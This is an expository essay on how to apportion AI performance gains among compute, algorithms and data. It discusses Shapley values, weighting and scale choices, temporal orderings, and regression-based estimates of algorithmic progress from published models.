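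Under the *null player* axiom, an input that never changes the result gets zero credit. Post-training is the same in both systems of the running example, so it gets zero credit, even if both systems would be useless without it.

*Additivity* applies when a gain is the sum of other gains. If a test has a mathematics part and a coding part, compute's contribution to the total score must equal its contributions to the mathematics and coding scores added together.

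An input's contribution can still be negative if the input makes the system worse in most combinations. The other contributions then add up to more than 100% of the gain. Audoly and colleagues warn that reading the results as proportions can be misleading in that case.

### Is the equal split a fact about causes?

The symmetry axiom produces the equal split. Shapley also proposed weighted versions of his value, which Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2022) describe. Each player has a positive weight, and the members of a coalition share their interaction in proportion to these weights. If compute has a weight of 2 and the other inputs have 1 each, compute gets 51.7 points, algorithms 25 and data 13.3. The total is still 90. A small enough or large enough weight brings compute's contribution arbitrarily close to 20 or 70, the same limits as in the table of orders.

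If the geneticist Lewontin (2006) is right, nothing about the two systems can make equal weights correct. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, he argues that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to put a number on each one's part in a single event. When two bricklayers build a wall together, counting each one's bricks is a fair way to compare their contributions. When one worker only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick makes no sense as a measure of who contributed more. Lewontin was criticizing claims about how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment.

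The argument applies to the 30 points that compute and algorithms produce together. These points appear only when both inputs are new, so no experiment could show that 15 of them come from compute. An analyst who credited compute with 20 would predict the same test results.

Lewontin also criticizes the usual workaround, which is to measure how much of the variation among individuals is associated with each cause. The result depends on which individuals are in the population. He describes cases in which two genotypes perform equally well on average over all temperatures, yet one appears clearly superior because the population lives mostly in the cold. The Shapley calculation for two particular AI systems avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a population, but its result depends on which two systems are chosen.

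Lewontin instead wants the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. In the running example, the list of gains for all eight combinations of old and new inputs is such a table. A developer could use it to predict the effect of reverting any input, but could not do so from the three Shapley values. For example, taking away the new compute reduces the gain by 70, and adding it to the old system produces a gain of 20, but compute's Shapley value is 43.3.

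Taylor (2006) objects in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors. A difference between two plant varieties is an effect, and finding the genes and soil conditions that produce it takes further work. The objection applies more to Lewontin's examples than to his argument about joint causes, but the distinction is also useful for AI. A contribution of 30.8 points from "algorithms" is the effect of replacing one bundle of code with another, and it doesn't show which change in the bundle mattered.

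The best defence of the Shapley value is that any method that divides the whole gain among inputs needs a rule for splitting their interactions, and most alternatives use a worse rule. Erdil and Besiroglu used it in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) because crediting inputs in a single order would have made their answer depend on which order they chose, and that choice was arbitrary. They averaged over all six orders and found algorithms roughly as important as compute.

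A common alternative is to estimate one input's effect and treat the rest of the gain as a residual. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of professionals working with language models, first estimates how fast newer models reduced the time that tasks took. It then estimates that training compute accounts for 56% of this effect and assigns the remaining 44% to algorithmic progress. The residual also includes users getting better at working with the models. The method used to estimate the effect of compute determines which share includes any interaction between compute and algorithms, and readers cannot tell which from the two percentages alone.

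The equal split is therefore a convention, though a reasonable one when there is no ground for favouring either input. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) considers markets in which several contributors to an AI model share its value. A convention is enough there, because the payments must add up to the total. An explanation of why one model outperforms another does not have to divide the whole total among the inputs, so it can list the interaction separately: compute alone 20, algorithms alone 10, data alone 5, and 55 points that no input produces by itself.

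### The units of performance

Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose the old system answers 5% of the test questions correctly and the new one 95%. The next table repeats the Shapley calculation in different units, with rounded shares.

| Unit | Compute | Algorithms | Data | Part of the gain that comes from interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test points | 48% | 34% | 18% | 61% |
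| Log-odds of a correct answer | 45% | 34% | 21% | 35% |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 41% | 35% | 25% | 86% |
| Rescaled points | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of a few points may be harder to achieve. On a scale that uses the logarithm of the error rate, halving errors from 10% to 5% counts as much as halving them from 80% to 40%. As a result, much of the gain comes at the end, when all three inputs are new.

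The last row shows that the interactions can disappear. The seven upgraded systems in the running example have gains of 5, 10, 20, 20, 35, 60 and 90 points. Replacing these with 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 keeps the systems in the same order from worst to best. Data alone now add 1, algorithms 2 and compute 3. Algorithms and data together add 3, compute and data add 4, compute and algorithms add 5, and all three add 6. The gain from every combination is the sum of its inputs' separate gains, so each input adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the inputs are added, and there is no interaction to divide.

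The test scores don't show which scale is right. The rescaled version treats the rise from 60 points to 90 as no bigger than the rise from 5 to 10, and whether that is sensible depends on how hard the questions are. Other scales also remove the interactions. For example, replacing the gains with 1, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 5 does so, and gives shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

When gains are additive in the chosen units, the order in which inputs are added does not matter, and each input's Shapley value is the amount it adds. Audoly and colleagues demonstrate this for a linear equation, where the formula averages identical numbers. Lewontin makes the same exception for causes whose effects add up. Additivity is easy to check for, because each input should contribute the same amount whether it is added first or last.

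Constant compute multipliers add up on a logarithmic scale. If one improvement multiplies effective compute by 10 and another by 2, the total is a factor of 20. In logarithms, the first accounts for 77% of the gain and the second for 23%, whichever comes first. Without logarithms, the total gain is 19 times the original compute. The improvements add 9 and 1 by themselves and another 9 through their interaction, which Shapley values split equally, giving shares of 71% and 29%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses logarithms when it attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a later change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data.

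Loss is another common unit, and it can give nearly the same answer as log compute. In the first section's example, which combines a new optimizer with ten times the compute, compute's Shapley share is just over two thirds in both units. The choice of unit matters more when the gain is large or the score is close to its maximum.

Some interactions remain on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which a miniature version of a modern image-recognition Transformer performed poorly when it had only as much compute as a network from 1989. If an architecture makes a system worse with little compute and better with a lot, its effect can't be constant on any such scale. The analyst then has to choose a rule for dividing the interaction or report it separately.

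### Merging and splitting inputs

Suppose an analyst combines algorithms and data into one factor called "software". Compute alone still adds 20 points, software alone adds 20, and the two together add 90. The interaction is now 50 points, so each factor gets 25 and ends up with 45. Compute rises from 43.3 points to 45 because it receives half of the former three-way interaction instead of a third.

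The change is small here because most of the interactions involve only two inputs. If the entire gain of 90 points required every input to be new, compute would get 45 points if the gain were divided between compute and software, but 30 if it were divided among compute, algorithms and data. Splitting algorithms into architecture and optimizer would reduce compute's share to 22.5 points. An analyst could make compute look unimportant by splitting the other inputs into more categories.

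Owen, a game theorist, proposed a partial remedy in 1977, which is to divide the gain between groups of inputs and then divide each group's part among its members. Audoly and colleagues recommend this for inputs that change together. It is equivalent to using only the orders in which the members of a group arrive one after the other. With algorithms and data as a group, four of the six orders remain, and the contributions are 45 for compute, 30 for algorithms and 15 for data. Dividing software more finely would no longer change compute's contribution. But someone still has to choose the groups, and data filtering and reinforcement learning are hard to place, as the first section showed.

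### Orders that could not have happened

The Shapley average gives every order equal weight, including those that no developer could have followed. Suppose the new data are a much larger body of text, which the old compute budget cannot process without shrinking the model. Any order that changes data before compute then includes a system that nobody could build. Excluding those orders leaves three, and averaging over them gives 30 points to compute, 35 to algorithms and 25 to data. This moves algorithms ahead of compute, although the scores of the remaining systems have not changed.

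Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, use dates to restrict the orders in which programs are added. They wanted to know how much each new program had advanced the state of the art, and thought the ordinary Shapley value was unfair to old programs that later ones had overtaken. Their example has four programs and three problems, X, Y and Z.

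| Program | Year | Problems solved | Loss if removed | Shapley value | Temporal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | X and Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2015 | X | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2015 | Y | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2017 | Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Program 1 solves more problems than any other, and the ordinary Shapley value splits the credit for problems X and Y between it and the older programs. The temporal Shapley value averages only over orders in which older programs come before newer ones. Programs 2 and 3 had solved both problems between them by 2015, so program 1 gets no credit under this method. For programs from the same year, the method still averages over every order. It also keeps versions of the four axioms, but symmetry applies only to programs from the same period.

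Kotthoff and colleagues applied both values to Quicksort, a sorting method that repeatedly splits a list around a chosen element, the pivot. They compared pivot-selection methods published between 1961 and 2009. The ordinary value ranked a 2009 version with two pivots first, as did a simple comparison of speed. The temporal value ranked the 1961 version with a random pivot first, because it had improved most on what came before. Among SAT solvers from competitions between 2007 and 2014, the 2014 solver dimetheus fell from first place to ninth under the temporal value. Strong early solvers could already handle many of the formulas on which dimetheus beat most of its rivals.

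Kotthoff and colleagues accept the ordinary Shapley value as a measure of how useful a program is now, but prefer the temporal Shapley value for crediting ideas. The temporal value favors earlier programs because their programs are substitutes. Once one has solved a problem, another adds nothing by solving it again. For inputs to an AI system, the temporal value can favor later arrivals instead. Compute, algorithms and data in the running example are complements, so each input gets the most credit when it arrives last.

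Other restrictions rely on dependencies instead of dates. *Rethinking Data Value* arranges contributions into ordered groups using records of where data came from, which operations used them and which earlier model each step built on. Fixing the order is easiest to justify when one step needs the output of another, as when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. It is harder to justify when two changes merely arrived in different months, because they could have arrived in the opposite order.

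### Changing the inputs gradually

Compute can move from its old level to its new one in many small steps. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Applied to AI inputs, their approach divides the change in each input into tiny pieces and introduces the pieces of all the inputs together.

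Let $c$, $a$ and $d$ stand for compute, algorithms and data, each going from 0 (old) to 1 (new). The following formula reproduces all eight gains in the running example:

$$g = 20c + 10a + 5d + 30ca + 10cd + 5ad + 10cad$$

At any point along the way, a small increase in compute raises the gain at the rate $20 + 30a + 10d + 10ad$. If all three inputs advance together, so that each equals $t$, compute's contribution is

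$$\int_0^1 (20 + 40t + 10t^2)\,dt = 43.3$$

This result again equals the Shapley value, but it changes if the inputs advance at different speeds. If algorithms and data lag behind compute, with $a = d = t^2$ while $c = t$, compute's contribution falls to 35.3, because more of its growth happens before the others have grown enough to increase its effect.

A Divisia decomposition, named after the economist François Divisia, uses the path that the inputs actually followed over time. Economists use it to divide economic growth among labour, capital and productivity, for which yearly figures trace the path fairly well. It avoids imaginary orders, but it makes the division depend on history, as the temporal Shapley value does. It also requires every intermediate point to be meaningful, and a training run can use half of the extra compute but usually not half of a new optimizer. Even for compute,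 "advancing together" is ambiguous, because equal steps in FLOP are not equal steps in its logarithm.

### The number of training runs

With $n$ inputs, each either old or new, there are $2^n$ possible systems. Three inputs give 8 systems, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. The number of orders grows even faster, but the orders share the same systems, so they don't require separate training runs. Fair tuning does require more runs. Trying three learning rates for each of 8 systems, for example, takes 24. Half of the systems use the new amount of compute, which makes the method impractical for the largest models even with three inputs.

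The averaging limits the effect of a measurement error. If the system with new compute and new algorithms scored 6 points too high by chance, compute's and algorithms' contributions would each rise by 1 point and data's would fall by 2.

The usual way to reduce the number of runs is to sample orders at random. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes how an earlier method, DataShapley, does this to value individual training examples. DataShapley adds examples one at a time in a random order, records the change in performance after each, and repeats the process with new orders. It stops partway through an order once further examples make a negligible difference, and counts the contributions of the rest as zero. This shortcut makes sense for a large dataset, where later examples usually add less, but it could fail badly for complementary inputs. In the running example, algorithms and data can add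 10 points each before compute adds 70, so an analyst who stopped after two small gains would miss most of the total.

Most work of this kind in machine learning assigns value to the data and takes the algorithm as given. *Who's responsible?* (2019) extends the Shapley framework to value both together. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the results of published image-recognition models and used it to predict the accuracy of each combination of old and new inputs, so they did not need to train any models. Calculating the results for every order then takes almost no computation, but the predictions for combinations that nobody has built are only as reliable as the formula.

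## Shares estimated from data on published models

Nobody has trained the well-known AI models of the past decade in every combination of old and new inputs, so most estimates of the inputs' shares come from a fitted formula like Erdil and Besiroglu's. Researchers collect the test score, training compute, dataset size and release date of many published models. They then choose a formula that predicts the score from the other three, and adjust its constants to fit the data. A Shapley calculation with three inputs needs scores for eight systems, only two of which are real. Researchers use the formula to estimate the scores of the other six, such as one with the algorithms of 2012 and the compute of 2020.

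### Release dates in place of algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted their formula to 124 image classifiers that other researchers had tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Few papers report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from each network's design and the number of images processed, or from the chips used and the training time. They took at most three models from each paper and left out re-implementations of old models, which may benefit from newer software libraries.

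Their formula treats accuracy $P$, the proportion of photographs that a model labels correctly, as the product of two S-shaped curves:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154 \ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063 \ln(\text{images})$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since 2012. Compute and images are multiples of the amounts used for AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition. Each curve rises from 0 to 1, so a shortage of compute or images limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is.

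Algorithmic progress enters the formula only through the date $t$, which captures whatever made later models better than earlier ones with the same compute and number of images. Two models with the same date, compute and data therefore get the same predicted accuracy, even if one has a much better design.

An example shows how the shares are calculated. With these constants, the formula predicts an accuracy of 61% for AlexNet, close to the actual 63%. Suppose a network from 2017 has 100 times AlexNet's compute and the same number of images.

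| System | Predicted accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of 2012, AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | |
| Algorithms of 2012, 100 times the compute | 71.2% | 10.5 |
| Algorithms of 2017, AlexNet's compute | 73.2% | 12.5 |
| Algorithms of 2017, 100 times the compute | 79.5% | 18.8 |

The Shapley shares are 55% for algorithms and 45% for compute. The separate gains add up to 23 points, which is more than the joint gain, so the interaction is negative, whereas in the running example it was positive. Nobody measured this interaction. It comes from the formula's S-shaped curves, which flatten as accuracy rises and leave less for a second improvement to add. A different formula could fit the published models about as well and give a different interaction.

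Erdil and Besiroglu made the same kind of calculation for pairs of real models, with data as a third input.

| Older model | Newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no increase |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ResNet50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

The first and last rows are the extremes of the whole set of pairs, and they barely change if the gain is measured in log-odds. The formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, so their share falls whenever compute and data grow faster. Several years passed between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, and the number of images stayed the same. BiT-L then used far more compute and images. The smaller share for algorithms after ResNeXt-101 therefore does not show that researchers had run out of ideas. Erdil and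 Besiroglu say they assumed a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a changing one.

The central estimate is that better algorithms double effective compute every nine months, but the 95% interval runs from about 4 months to 25. The estimated yearly improvement in the use of data is too small to distinguish from zero. Between 2% and 5% of the fits to resampled versions of the dataset gave a very different solution. The published shares have no intervals, so their decimal places suggest more precision than the method has.

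A simpler method is to choose a level of accuracy and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. The result depends heavily on the level chosen. With the same method, Erdil and Besiroglu got a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.7 months for 88%. Early models might not reach a high level of accuracy with any amount of compute, so choosing a high level makes almost the whole gain look algorithmic.

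### Two compute shares from one paper

Ho and colleagues applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on a collection of older texts. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. With the fitted constants, the version they chose is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.068}}\,e^{-0.004t} + \frac{B}{D^{0.040}}\,e^{-0.036t}$$

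where $L$ is the loss, $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and $t$ is the time in years. $A$ and $B$ are constants that differ between the test texts. The first term is the loss that comes from having a finite model, and the second is the loss that comes from having a finite amount of text. Each shrinks a little every year even if $N$ and $D$ stay the same, and this yearly shrinkage is what the paper counts as algorithmic progress.

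A year of progress shrinks the first term as much as making the model 6% larger would, because $0.004/0.068 \approx 0.06$. It shrinks the second term as much as training on about 2.5 times as much text would, because $e^{0.036/0.040} \approx 2.5$. Together, these gains double effective compute about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The Shapley calculation divides the improvement between pairs of models into four parts. A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a simpler forerunner of the LSTM.

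| Older model | Newer model | More parameters | More text | Better use of parameters | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Between the RNN of 2012 and GPT-3, scaling accounts for 81% of the improvement and algorithms for 19%. Scaling here includes the increase in training text, since training compute is roughly $6ND$ for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. Erdil and Besiroglu list data separately from compute, so the compute shares in the two papers are not directly comparable. For the step from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, compute and data together account for 75%, much closer to the language-model results.

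The estimate of the total gain is far more reliable than its split between better use of parameters and better use of text. Neither yearly trend is statistically significant by itself. In refits, a higher estimate for one comes with a lower estimate for the other, so the total varies less. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from text to parameters.

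Because the formula uses dates in place of algorithms, it can miss the effect of a major architectural change. In the row for the LSTM and the Transformer, it attributes only 21% of the improvement to algorithms because it allows for just two years of average progress. When Ho and colleagues gave Transformers a separate constant, they estimated that the new architecture alone was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

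The same paper also contains a simpler estimate of compute's share. If the average rate of algorithmic progress held from 2014 to 2023, it multiplied effective compute by about 22,000, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. In logarithms to base 10, compute contributes 6.0 and algorithms 4.3, so compute's share is $6.0/10.3$, or 58%. The paper's summary of the Shapley results puts compute's share at 60–95%.

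Most of the difference comes from which models are compared. The 58% describes nine years of growth at average rates, while each Shapley result describes one pair of models. The 2018 Transformer and GPT-2 are only about a year apart, so the formula allows for little algorithmic progress, and scale's share is 95%. The RNN and the LSTM are four years apart and differ less in scale, so scale's share is 59%.

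Measuring progress by the reduction in loss instead of log effective compute also changes the shares, but by a smaller amount. Doubling the effective amount of text counts as much as doubling the effective size of the model in effective compute, but not in the formula for the loss, where twice as many parameters reduce the first term by 4.6% and twice as much text reduces the second by 2.7%. Nearly all of the measured algorithmic progress acts like extra text, so it reduces the loss by less than expected from its multiplier. If the two terms start out equal and the million-fold growth in compute is split evenly between parameters and text, compute's Shapley share is about 65% when measured by the reduction in loss, compared with 58% in log effective compute.

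These shares do not show how the gains of models released after 2023 divide among their inputs, because the newest models in the dataset date from that year and the formula covers only pre-training.

### Laboratories choose their own compute

Better algorithms and larger training runs have tended to arrive together, which makes it hard for any regression to separate them. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a further problem, which would remain even if the dataset were enormous. To keep the mathematics short, the note considers only the amount of text:

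$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,t - \beta\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a laboratory's advantage, meaning how much better its algorithms are than the average for that year. The argument has five steps.

1. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted has no $\varepsilon$, so it gives every laboratory the same algorithms at any given time. In reality, some laboratories are ahead of others.
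2. Outsiders cannot observe $\varepsilon$, so they cannot add it to the regression.
3. Laboratories can test their algorithms in small experiments before they decide how much data and compute to use. Their choice of $D$ is therefore probably related to $\varepsilon$.
4. If so, the regression attributes part of the effect of $\varepsilon$ to $D$, and the estimate of $\beta$ is too high or too low.
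5. The rate of algorithmic progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, so an estimate of $\beta$ that is too low makes progress look too fast, and one that is too high makes it look too slow.

The direction of the bias is uncertain. Laboratories with strong data-engineering teams may have both the largest datasets and the best algorithms, in which case the published rate is too low. But a laboratory that is already ahead because of its algorithms has less reason to pay for more data. If that pattern is more common, the published rate is too high.

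Whitfill tested the size of the effect in a simulation that used the dataset sizes and dates collected by Ho and colleagues. The simulation set the true rate of improvement in the use of data at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's advantage and its dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed the laboratories' algorithms differed.

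Experiments that train a series of models with the same algorithms avoid the selection problem, so they provide a rough check. They put $\beta$ at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. On a first pass, the published rate of progress would then be about nine times too high. This factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so algorithmic progress of threefold a year would become about 13% a year.

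Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noted that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the two exponents are hard to tell apart. The note's own equations also suggest that selection cannot explain the whole gap. In those equations, the average yearly fall in log loss equals dataset growth times $\beta$, plus $\beta_{\text{year}}$. The regression estimates this sum correctly even when it divides it wrongly between the two terms. If $\beta$ were 0.37, dataset growth of about 12% a year would explain the entire fall. Datasets have grown much faster than that, which would mean that algorithms had been getting worse. The simplified equations ignore model size and irreducible loss, so this is not a proof, but it is a reason to treat the factor of nine as a warning about the original estimates rather than a correction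 to them.

In the 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho accepted the criticism and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still defends an estimate of several-fold progress a year. His best guess, which includes better data and post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. One of his arguments is that estimates from different methods all show rapid progress, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on published models. Another is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with the same training compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. With updated data, the 95% interval for the 2024 estimate has widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

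Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers could randomly assign compute or algorithms in experiments, or look for events that changed a laboratory's compute but not the quality of its algorithms. An unexpected delay in a chip delivery might qualify.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a step towards the first remedy by estimating the benefit of compute only within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. It measures capability on a single scale that combines 38 tests. Three families had enough results, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Their capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Subtracting the effect of compute from the scores of frontier models left a rise of 0.297 a year. Algorithms therefore reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six,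 each year.

This avoids confusing a laboratory's advantage with the effect of its compute when estimating $k$, but it makes the result depend on very few models. The slope from Llama 2 gives fourfold progress a year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The method also assumes that every other developer gets the same benefit from compute as Meta. The same paper finds that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so algorithms would account for roughly half of the rise. The paper's range for progress at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so their share could be from under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

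These disagreements matter because forecasters use the estimates as inputs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) draws on the 2022 and 2024 papers to model whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, a share that ranges from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and finds that knowing the rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns that data from AI companies could help resolve.

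### Dividing a gain and dividing the variation

The regression by Mertens and colleagues has a separate term for the developer, which captures some of the differences between laboratories that the earlier formulas leave out. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and predicts the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro:

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{constant} + 0.789 \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model effect}$$

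The period term measures progress that all developers shared in each of three periods of roughly equal length. The developer term measures how much better or worse a company's models are than expected from their compute and date. The model effect is the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from the other terms.

Mertens and colleagues used this regression to divide the variation in scores. The regression explains 53% of the variation, a proportion known as its $R^2$. They split this among the three explanatory terms using the Shapley method with $R^2$ in place of the gain, which means refitting the regression with every combination of the terms. Compute accounts for 32% of the total variation, and the period and developer terms together account for 21%. The other 47% is unexplained variation among individual models.

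The regression can also break down the gain from one model to another by multiplying the difference in each term by its coefficient. The terms add up in log-odds, so there is no interaction to divide among them. Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, scored 30.2% after correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last, scored 84.6%.

| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
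|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than 100% of the gain here but only 32% of the variation, because many of the 809 models used similar amounts of compute. Among the 122 models from major developers, it accounts for 45% of the variation.

The way the dataset was built also lowers compute's share of the variation. Most entries are versions of just 211 base models, which other developers have often trained further for particular purposes. Few of these developers disclose how much text they used, so Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version the compute of its base model. Compute cannot explain differences between models with the same recorded compute, so the developer and model terms capture most of the effects of post-training.

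The paper's best-known figure, that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, comes from a separate calculation that divides a single model's predicted score, rather than a gain or the variation among models. Compute's share of that score rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on where one starts counting compute, and there is no obvious starting point. Shares of a gain are easier to interpret because the older model provides a starting point.

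The model effect of −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 fell further below expectations for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B did for a Meta model, or exceeded them by less. At the regression's rate of 0.789 per tenfold increase in compute, this gap is equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of about 44. It may have arisen because GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model, because the benefit of compute shrinks at large scales, or because the figure for GPT-4.5's compute is wrong.

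The paper offers some evidence that extra compute helps less at large scales. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the regression only to the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute was worth 0.467 log-odds instead of 0.789. At that rate, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gained, or two-thirds, and shared progress would account for another 0.8. Compute would still be the largest factor, but it would no longer explain the whole gain.

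The compute figures for proprietary models are also uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or the amount of text it was trained on, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 such models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the compute figure for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, correcting it while keeping the coefficients the same would lower compute's contribution from 2.9 to 2.1 and shrink the model effect from −1.3 to −0.5. The total would not change, so the error would not be visible in the table.

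Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 793 models that did not depend on those estimates, and scaling remained the main source of progress among the best models. This supports the original finding, but for a different frontier, because the excluded models include many of the strongest.

They also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their data did not include the compute used for that reasoning. Adding these models lowered the estimated share of frontier progress that came from scale, although scale still contributed the most. Reasoning models soon became dominant at the frontier, so the paper's conclusion applies best to the period just before that.

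### Whatever compute does not explain

Residual accounting needs the least data of these methods. It credits algorithms with whatever part of the gain compute does not explain. Economists have long used a similar method to explain economic growth. They subtract the contributions of labour and capital and attribute the remainder, called the Solow residual after Robert Solow, to technology.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* splits gains between compute and algorithms by subtraction. The study randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of model progress reduced task time by about 8.3%. A tenfold increase in training compute reduced it by about 6%, and compute grew about sixfold a year, so compute accounted for 4.8 percentage points a year. The paper attributes the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms.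 The resulting split is 58% to 42%, as reported in the paper's discussion, but the abstract gives 56% to 44%.

Two percentage points matter little compared with the uncertainty in the effect of compute. The estimated effect is only about one standard error from zero and is not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.31$). Even if the total were known exactly, a 95% interval for compute's share would run from roughly −50% to 170%. The experiment shows fairly clearly that newer models saved people more time, but it provides almost no evidence about how much of the improvement came from compute.

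A larger experiment of the same design would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not remove a possible bias that arises because the study randomized which models people used, not how much compute each model had. Compute grew quickly during the period, so the models with the most compute also tended to be the newest. The measured benefit of compute may therefore include some of the benefit of newer algorithms, which would make the residual too small. If the developers with the weakest algorithms used the most compute to catch up, the residual would be too large.

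The residual in the productivity study includes better data as well as the growth in users' skill mentioned earlier. The yearly trends in the formulas for image classifiers and language models are also residuals, except that the analysts forced them to grow at a constant rate. In language models, the trend probably includes increases in the length of text that a model can take into account when it predicts the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer texts may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from everything they classed as algorithmic progress.

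## Crossing model recipes with datasets

Nearly all of the algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured in language models acts like extra training text. Their formula cannot show whether algorithms learned more from the same text or the text itself improved.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho considers Millidge's argument the best case for this view and summarizes the evidence. Developers have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Architectures have changed less. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as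 efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to explain by the differences in their design. Millidge also gives the example of Qwen3, another Chinese model, which performs far better than Llama 2 with almost the same architecture.

One objection is that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a 6,930-fold efficiency gain by 2023 to specific changes other than better data. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, which leaves only a factor of 3.2 for data and everything else. *On the Origin* does not claim that data make up this remainder. But both figures are based on loss, and better data may raise test scores by more than the loss would suggest.

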